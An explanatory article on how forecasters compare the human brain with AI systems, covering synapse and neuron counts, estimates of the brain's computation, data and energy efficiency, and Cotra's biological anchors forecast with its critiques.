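# Brain comparisons as evidence in AI forecasting: data efficiency and energy

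## What is being compared when a brain is set beside an AI system?

Forecasters estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities often start from the human brain, the only thing known to have them already. Most of their arguments rely on two facts. People learn to talk, reason and practise a trade from far less data than AI models are trained on, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. They have used these facts to estimate how much computing human-level AI needs, to argue that current AI lacks something essential, and to guess how much cheaper AI could become.

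Each of these uses compares a quantity from biology with one from computing, such as a synapse with a parameter or a childhood with a training run. The computing quantity is easier to specify.

### How a model learns and how it runs

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. The units loosely imitate the neurons in a brain, and each connection between them has a strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls these strengths weights. The weights and some other adjustable numbers make up the network's parameters. Training sets their values, rather than a programmer.

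A language model takes in text as tokens, pieces that average roughly three quarters of an English word. For example, "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able", according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for lay readers by the USCC, a US congressional commission on China.

A model's parameters start out random. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have made that token more likely, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International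 AI Safety Report 2026*. In the second phase, post-training, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, a stage engineers call inference. A brain has no such division, since its synapses keep changing while it works. Anyone comparing the two therefore has to specify whether they mean a trained model answering a question or the whole of its training.

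Both stages require computation, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication (Our World in Data, 2025). FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. By the common convention, set out in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, this total covers only the final version of the system, not failed attempts or preliminary experiments.

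A short rule gives a good estimate of that total, and the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, shows where it comes from. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass to work out the corrections. That costs about twice as much, because the program must trace the error back to both the weights and their inputs. Running a model therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes about 6:

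training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out the computation needed for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which uses the same rule, treats this computation as small when the text has fewer tokens than about twelve times the network's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token).

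*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, follows the standard practice of counting only the active parameters. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives a training total of 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes about 98 billion FLOP per token. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the training total about 33 times too high. Comparing a model's size with a brain's involves the same choice between total and active parameters.

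### Three kinds of efficiency

People who call the brain more efficient than AI may mean any of three things. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. Energy efficiency is how much computation or useful work it gets from each joule.

Data efficiency and energy efficiency can vary independently. Suppose a plant nursery wants software to spot a leaf disease in photographs, and two programs both reach 95% accuracy. Program A learns from few pictures, processing each one thousands of times, and runs on a newer chip. Program B processes each picture only once but needs many more of them.

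| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs needed | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| FLOP per photograph | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| FLOP per joule | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |
| Energy used (joules) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Program A learns from a thousandth of the data that Program B needs. It uses ten times as much computation, but its training takes a tenth of the energy, entirely because its chip is more efficient. If the nursery swapped the two machines, training would take 10 million joules for Program A and 10,000 for Program B.

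The small amount of text a person encounters while growing up is evidence about sample efficiency, and the brain's 20 watts are evidence about energy efficiency. Neither measures how much computation the brain does to learn, so neither is enough to show whether the brain is more compute-efficient than a model. A learner could need little data because it does a lot of computation on each piece, as Program A does.

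### The brain's numbers

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. This figure replaced an older one of 100 billion, which had become standard around 1991 without any clear study behind it. The newer figure comes from a count published by Azevedo and colleagues in 2009. They turned brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, which let them estimate the total by counting small samples. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that they examined the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 and found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion.

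The familiar figure of 86 billion neurons comes from only four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated how uncertain this makes the average. The standard error is the standard deviation of 8.1 billion divided by the square root of four. Multiplying it by 3.182, the statistical factor for so small a sample, gives a margin of about 13 billion either way, so the average for men could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely could find used the same technique on five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion for the true mean. The women's brains were lighter and older, but the difference has no settled explanation. Roberto Lent, whose group made the second count, nonetheless defended the familiar figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He also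 stressed how hard it is to do research on post-mortem human brains.

The dispute over the number of neurons hardly matters for forecasting, because the range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two and the other uncertainties in brain comparisons are far larger. Neurons are also a poor match for parameters. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and the great majority of those are tiny cells with only a few incoming connections each.

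The closer counterpart of a parameter is the synapse, the connection between two neurons. Common estimates put the total at 100 to 150 trillion, but researchers calculate this number because no one has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because every synapse belongs to two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses implies an average of about 2,300 per neuron, and 150 trillion implies about 3,500. Since that average is uncertain, published totals vary widely. The lecture notes *Computational Foundations* give about 100 trillion, while Aberlin's magazine editorial *Special Delivery* gives a quadrillion, ten times as many.

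By common estimates, a brain has some 60 to 90 times as many synapses as DeepSeek's model has parameters, or 2,000 to 3,000 times as many if only active parameters are counted. But according to *Computational Foundations*, it is unknown how comparable a synapse is to a parameter. A synapse is noisy and stores its strength less precisely than a computer stores a number, but it can change on several timescales at once, which an ordinary parameter cannot.

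The power figure of about 20 watts is less contentious. It amounts to roughly a fifth of what a resting adult body uses.

The last quantity is time, which forecasters use to turn a speed into a total. A scientist finishes training at roughly age thirty, or about 950 million seconds, which forecasters round to a billion. If a brain did the equivalent of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, for instance, it would do 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years, about the same as the training compute of DeepSeek's model. That speed is only an illustration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that estimates of the brain's real speed differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), depending on what researchers measure and how.

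### What forecasters conclude from the comparison

One line of argument treats the brain as proof that a certain amount of computing is enough to do everything people can do. A brain is a physical object that does a finite amount of work. If that work can be expressed in FLOP, a machine with that much computing could in principle do the same things, and trends in the price of computing suggest when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* paraphrases the report's question as what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

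This argument must assume that a FLOP count captures what matters about the brain's work. It must also assume that developers will have a method for turning that much computation into the brain's abilities, since the brain shows only that some arrangement works. Karnofsky describes this second assumption as the idea that computing power is the bottleneck. Training also takes researchers, experiments and a way to give the AI an enormous number of tries at the task, and any of these might be harder to get than chips. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they write that the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

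A different argument holds that if a child becomes fluent with a small fraction of the text a model needs, the model must be learning in the wrong way, and more data and chips will not make up for what it lacks. This reasoning suits a broader camp that Sarma and colleagues call paradigm shift advocates, who expect AGI to require significant advances beyond scaling up present methods. Sarma and colleagues' main example of such an advocate is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that models that produce text one token at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan.

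Anyone who argues this way must assume that the gap comes from how brains and AI systems learn, not from the resources each has for learning. A newborn's brain already has a structure shaped by evolution, and a child has eyes, hands and people who answer back. They must also assume that the missing ingredient is necessary for AGI and wouldn't just make it cheaper. To conclude that AGI will arrive late, they must further assume, as Karnofsky spells out, that researchers can't make the required breakthroughs in the coming decades.

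The same gap can support nearly the opposite expectation if it is taken as a measure of how much improvement remains. If the brain learns from a thousandth of the data, or does the same work on a thousandth of the power, then a thousandfold improvement must be physically possible, and someone may find it. Karnofsky gives a similar reason why AI might arrive sooner than the biological anchors report projects: researchers could discover far better approaches that make training much more efficient. This reasoning depends on the thousandfold figure comparing the same task at the same standard. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the source of the brain's advantage on their own hardware, soon enough to affect the forecast. Even then, the brain would show only that a certain level of efficiency is reachable, since nothing in the comparison implies that evolution found the best possible design.

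## How much computation does the brain do, and what dates were drawn from it?

Unlike a computer chip, a brain has no rated speed in FLOP/s, so researchers have to estimate how many operations a computer would need to reproduce whatever in the brain's activity matters for thinking. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually triggers a release of chemicals that raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, which fires its own spike if its voltage crosses a threshold.

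Carlsmith (2020) wrote a detailed report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and Cotra drew on his analysis for her own forecast there. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. That number may be higher than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, although a better design might use far fewer.

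### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith's main method multiplies the number of synapses by how often a spike reaches each one and by the number of operations assigned to each spike's arrival. He estimates that there are 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed an average that high. But spikes use energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated the actual average there at 0.16 spikes per second, and Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1.

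The simplest way to model a spike's arrival is to add the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage. This takes 1 FLOP, and the operation can be fairly imprecise, since most estimates put a synapse's storage at only a few bits. A real synapse's effect also rises and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. An upper figure of 100 FLOP is well above his estimate.

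| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per event | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the program may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has reached it. A simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the same number of neurons. Carlsmith thinks this model is already more detailed than necessary. Learning adds computation too, but many of the changes involved are slow, and he expects 1 to 100 FLOP per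 event to cover them.

He therefore keeps 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his range, with a best guess of about 10¹⁵. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

Much of this depends on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps a second and one FLOP per update, that takes 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

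The method also lacks a worked example to test it on. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is little evidence of whether the FLOP/s figure is too low, though it shows how poorly anyone understands what neurons are doing.

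### Estimates that do not count synapses

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure what the computer needs, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. About a million fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting on edges or movement in one patch of the view ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations:

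1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses. That gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. But the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that leave an animal's retina, and Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's figure. Scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because the networks' designers aimed for accuracy and may have used far more computation than the retina's task requires.

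Carlsmith also made an estimate from image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the brain does comparable work (0.01% to 0.1% in his middle case) and how much more computation fully human-level recognition would need (100 times). The result is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He suggests that the exercise may be like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and admits that he made these inputs up.

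Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, may set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This number is an upper bound on FLOP/s only if each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP can replace that operation. Several of the experts Carlsmith asked found this bound plausible and expected the true requirement to be orders of magnitude lower.

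The research group AI Impacts looked at communication instead. It estimated how many times per second signals cross connections in the brain, and how many such crossings a few existing computers perform per FLOP. If the brain had the same ratio as those computers, it would do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain may have a different ratio, and Carlsmith reports the estimate but did not vet it.

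### The argument for 10¹⁴ or less

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for the bottom of the range. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher figure comes from assuming that every neuron has the thousands of synapses found on the cortex's large pyramidal cells. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, and considers 1 FLOP enough for each spike arriving at a synapse. These values multiply to 10¹³ FLOP/s.

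Byrnes then reduces his estimate by a further factor of perhaps 100, because imitating neurons takes more computation than directly doing what they do. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He later added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

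Carlsmith makes the same point with the V100, a data-centre chip. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less.

Taken at face value, the factor of 100 would lower the estimate for the brain to 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Byrnes acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor. He claims only that 10¹⁴ is a "very conservative upper bound" for running a human-level AI, which is about the speed of one high-end gaming graphics card in 2023. His figure assumes that researchers will understand the brain's methods well enough to implement them efficiently. His biggest doubt is that they will miss an important principle and compensate with brute force. The calculator and the console show how much counting parts can overestimate computation, but engineers already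 knew what those machines were doing, and nobody knows that for most of the brain.

Memory may also be a tighter limit than arithmetic. A program that stored every synapse separately would need far more memory than a gaming graphics card has, and the AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that training a human-level AI would take around 1,000 cards for this reason. Byrnes replies that the brain's synapses hold much less information than their number suggests. He first estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of knowledge, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books.

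### The argument for 10²¹ or more

If each neuron is itself a complicated computer, all these figures could be far too low. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated one neuron is. They took a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the cortex, fed random signals into its synapses, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. Accurate prediction required a network of five to eight layers.

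Carlsmith used a 2020 draft of the study to calculate how much computation its seven-layer network needs. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond it predicts, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. A hundred billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. His central estimate for the whole brain works out to only about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, two million times less.

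The network needed so many layers because of one type of receptor in the cell, called NMDA. When the team removed the receptor's effect from the model of the cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This makes the result more informative because it ties the complexity to a known mechanism.

The neuron may still contribute less computation than the large network's size suggests. Beniaguev and colleagues said that a smaller network might do the same job, and they were predicting both the exact timing of spikes and the cell's voltage, which may be more precision than thinking requires. Predicting a neuron may also take more computation than matching its abilities. As Carlsmith points out, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does. To test a neuron's abilities directly, Beniaguev's team proposed teaching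 a living one to recognise handwritten digits, which a network of that size can do. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

Plans to copy the brain's physical workings give even higher numbers. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating all its molecules in real time would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Such a simulation would presumably think, but as with the transistors in the calculator, the figure is for the computation needed to copy the machinery, which could be far more than is needed to do its work.

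These disagreements greatly affect any forecast date. If the price of computing halves every two years, each tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computation delays an affordable machine by six to seven years. Going from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top would delay it by about 27 years.

### Dating human-level AI by its hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec multiplied his retina estimate by 10,000 to get 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the historical fall in computing prices and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. These dates are for hardware, but they also served as a forecast of AI because Moravec believed that little else was holding the field back. In a later exchange that Carlsmith quotes, he called computer power "the pacing factor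 for AI".

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast, but human-level AI had not followed by 2010. In 2003 Virginia Tech built the System X supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million, and it ran at just over 10¹³ FLOP/s. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could match that speed, though with less precise arithmetic.

By then, Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he multiplied his figure for the retina by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's. He nevertheless moved the date for cheap machines from 2030 to the 2020s, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than before. This was also a good hardware forecast. The gaming card that Byrnes uses as his example was on sale by January 2023 and runs at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

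The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast from a count of connections. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) multiplies 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and predicts that a $1,000 computer would match this by 2019. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed in 2013, but cheap machines missed the date, and the 2023 gaming card was still about 240 times too slow. Most of the error comes from the 200 calculations per second, which is at least 200 times the firing rate Carlsmith considers realistic. With one calculation per second for each connection, Kurzweil's estimate would have been 10¹⁴, and that card would have come close to matching it.

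| Forecast | Brain's speed (calculations per second) | Predicted hardware | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million machine before 2010 | Reached in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 machine by 2030 | Reached by a graphics card in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Cheap machines in the 2020s | Nearly reached by a gaming card on sale in January 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine by 2019 | Missed |

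Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he devoted a chapter to the software, which he thought researchers would obtain largely by reverse-engineering the brain, and he predicted human-level AI for 2029. That forecast could still prove right. But reverse-engineering the brain has contributed little so far, since today's language models learned their abilities from text and feedback.

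Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, started from growth in computing but gave a range of dates rather than the year when a machine would cross some threshold. At the end of 2009 he wrote on his blog that roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive around 2025, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he traced his forecast back to reading Kurzweil's 1999 book and still gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. 2025 ended without agreement that AGI had arrived, but most of his range is still in the future. People disagree about what counts as human-level, so his forecast is harder to grade than Moravec's, which can be checked by measuring a machine's speed.

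When the hardware reached Moravec's figure, there was still no trained program to run on it. Carlsmith notes that training a system takes far more computation than using it. Training one image classifier he cites took a billion times as much computation as using it to label a single picture.

The gap is far larger for language models. DeepSeek's model from the previous section takes about 98 billion FLOP per token. At full efficiency, and with enough memory, System X could have run it at about 100 tokens per second, much faster than anyone talks. But training the model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken System X about 31,000 years. In 2003 nobody had gathered the text to train such a network or knew how to design one, either.

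To get a date for AI from the brain's speed, a forecaster therefore also needs to estimate how much computation it takes to produce the right software. The simplest such estimate, the lifetime anchor in Cotra's report, multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a childhood.

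## How did the biological anchors report turn the brain into a date?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) centres its forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on the cost of training. Cotra released the report as a draft. In her announcement, she called its numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its charts on social media.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra said the test was whether the economy would grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She imagined one trained model that people would copy and use everywhere, so that she had something whose cost she could estimate. A "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person would be enough, and a somewhat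 less capable model might be too.

Her procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate how much training compute such a model would need if developers used the methods of 2020.
2. Project how much compute the best-funded project could afford in each later year, and how far better methods would reduce the amount needed.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the needed amount.

The report uses the brain in its first step. There is no agreed way to count the computation that went into making a human mind, since the count could start at birth or at the first animal with neurons. Cotra therefore made six estimates, called the biological anchors, and gave each a probability. Her combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

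### A childhood's worth of computation

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's speed by a billion seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's 2026 model used nearly ten times as much training compute as this total of 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would be enough only if a machine could learn about as well as a child does from about as much experience. Cotra did not think 2020 methods could do that, so she multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she described as somewhat arbitrary.

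Part of Cotra's evidence was how much data existing models needed. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, had about 200. None of them came close to transforming the economy. Cotra also suspected that evolution gives babies a head start, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects behave. Researchers would have to build this into a model, or the model would have to use computation to learn it.

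The multiplication gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra then raised it to 10²⁸, because the absence of transformative AI in 2020 was evidence against the lowest values. AlphaStar's training used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute, or a few times more, had been enough to train a transformative model, she would have expected some company to have built one already. She therefore gave no probability to values below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher values. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

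### Scaling up a neural network

For three of the other anchors, Cotra used the size of the finished model to estimate how much data it would take to train. She assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount is three or four words, regardless of hardware speed.

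Cotra derived the number of parameters from the model's computing speed. In typical networks of 2020, each parameter accounted for 1 to 100 FLOP each time the network ran. She expected a model working at a human pace to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. From these ranges she settled on roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, within Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses.

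She then estimated how much data it takes to train that many parameters, by extrapolating from existing models:

data points = 1,700 × parameters⁰·⁸

By this formula, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

The last input is how much experience counts as one data point, which Cotra called the horizon length. In her long-horizon anchor, the middle value is about a year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. Multiplying everything together gives the training compute:

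10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra's own median for the long horizon is about 10³⁸ FLOP. She gave the inputs ranges of values and combined the ranges with a computer program, so multiplying the middle values does not reproduce her medians exactly. The product is about 7 times her median for the medium horizon and about 20 times her median for the short one.

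The difference between human and machine data efficiency explains much of the gap between these anchors and the lifetime anchor. For a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the lifetime anchor's initial 10²⁷ FLOP would cover 100 lifetimes of experience, about as much as GPT-3 had. The short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP would cover a million lifetimes, and the long-horizon median would cover ten trillion. The lifetime anchor therefore assumes that a model of this size can learn with something closer to a person's efficiency. The neural network anchors instead extrapolate from the data needs of 2020 models to a much larger network. Cotra trusted them more, partly because she knew of no plausible way to cut data needs so drastically within a few years.

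### How long before the model finds out whether it succeeded

Horizon length is how much experience a model needs before it gets one useful learning signal. A language model gets one after every token, so its horizon is very short. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost, and a student may work on a maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. In evolution, one data point is an animal's life, and the signal is whether the animal produces offspring.

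Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered any value from 1 second to 32 years plausible and divided that span into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand: short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days), and long (12 days to 32 years).

Her case for long horizons also starts from people's ability to learn from little data. She thought a model could transform the economy on its own only if it learned new jobs or fields of research about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method makes the same kind of small correction after every example, whereas people can reason about what a particular experience should teach them. After decades of use, that method still did not learn from far fewer examples than before. Developers would therefore probably need meta-learning, which means using the standard method to train a model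 that has its own, better way of learning.

Natural selection did something like this to animals. But finding out which of two similar animals learned better took roughly a generation, which for most of our ancestors lasted months or years. If developers need tests that long, each data point contains months or years of experience. Cotra imagined populations of models competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, where years of subjective time would pass in far less real time.

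Developers can also shorten the horizon. A human trainer can reward an action that is likely to pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also train a model on single steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. Dota 2 games last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to win them with a horizon of about two minutes, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy didn't stop it from winning.

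Most real jobs mix short and long tasks, and Cotra used a simple model to show how much the mixture matters. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that play out in one second, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation. Cotra had no measurements she could use to determine which share was closer to the truth.

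### How far behind the brain was the AI of 2020?

Cotra got the model's speed of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second by adjusting the brain's 10¹⁵ twice. She divided by about ten because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

In the interview, Cotra gave eyes and cameras as an example. Eyes have more megapixels, take up less space and need less energy to make. Solar panels turn more of the sunlight into energy than leaves do, but they are far more expensive to manufacture. Filan was surprised that blind evolution could beat human engineers, and Cotra replied that evolution had had billions of years, compared with about a hundred for camera designers. The researcher Paul Christiano had briefly surveyed such pairs for her report and found that human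 inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the natural version and were 1,000 to 100,000 times as costly to manufacture.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, objected to this reasoning in 2026, and Alexander relayed the objection in *Open Thread 422*. Schneider-Joseph quoted Cotra's estimate as about 300 times worse than the brain (2.5 orders of magnitude), give or take a factor of ten. The estimate drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the V100 chip's FLOP per watt. He pointed out that most of these have little to do with how good learning algorithms were in 2020, and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

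A V100 GPU performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on roughly 300 watts, while the brain, by Carlsmith's estimate, does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ on 20 watts. The brain therefore does about 150 times as much computation per watt. This calculation doesn't involve learning algorithms, so it would give the same result whatever researchers had discovered about them by 2020.

This is a serious problem for a forecast that starts with 2020 methods and adds later algorithmic progress. If the penalty does not measure the state of algorithms in 2020, there is no particular reason to start counting progress from then. The penalty also has a large effect, because a bigger model needs more computation per second and more data. Without the factor of a hundred, the model would run at 10¹⁴ FLOP per subjective second and have a hundredth as many parameters. Its training compute would fall by a factor of about 4,000, bringing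 the long-horizon anchor down to roughly where Cotra put the medium one.

Alexander asked people who had studied the report more closely, "did we all just miss this?" Cotra's original text contains a partial answer. The objection applies to her estimate of the model's size but not to her formula for data, which she took from the machine learning of the time. She also made one rough check against the models of 2020. Her assumptions implied that those models should be much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. But there is no accepted scale for comparing GPT-3 with a bee, so the check could have caught only a very large error.

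### The genome and all of evolution

The genome anchor uses the same speed and a horizon of about five years, but it replaces the network's 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and there are far fewer possible genomes than possible brains. With so few parameters, training needs far fewer data points, and the median falls to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

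Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at a time instead of 1 to 100. She thought the genome was more useful for guessing how many of an ordinary network's data points would need a long horizon.

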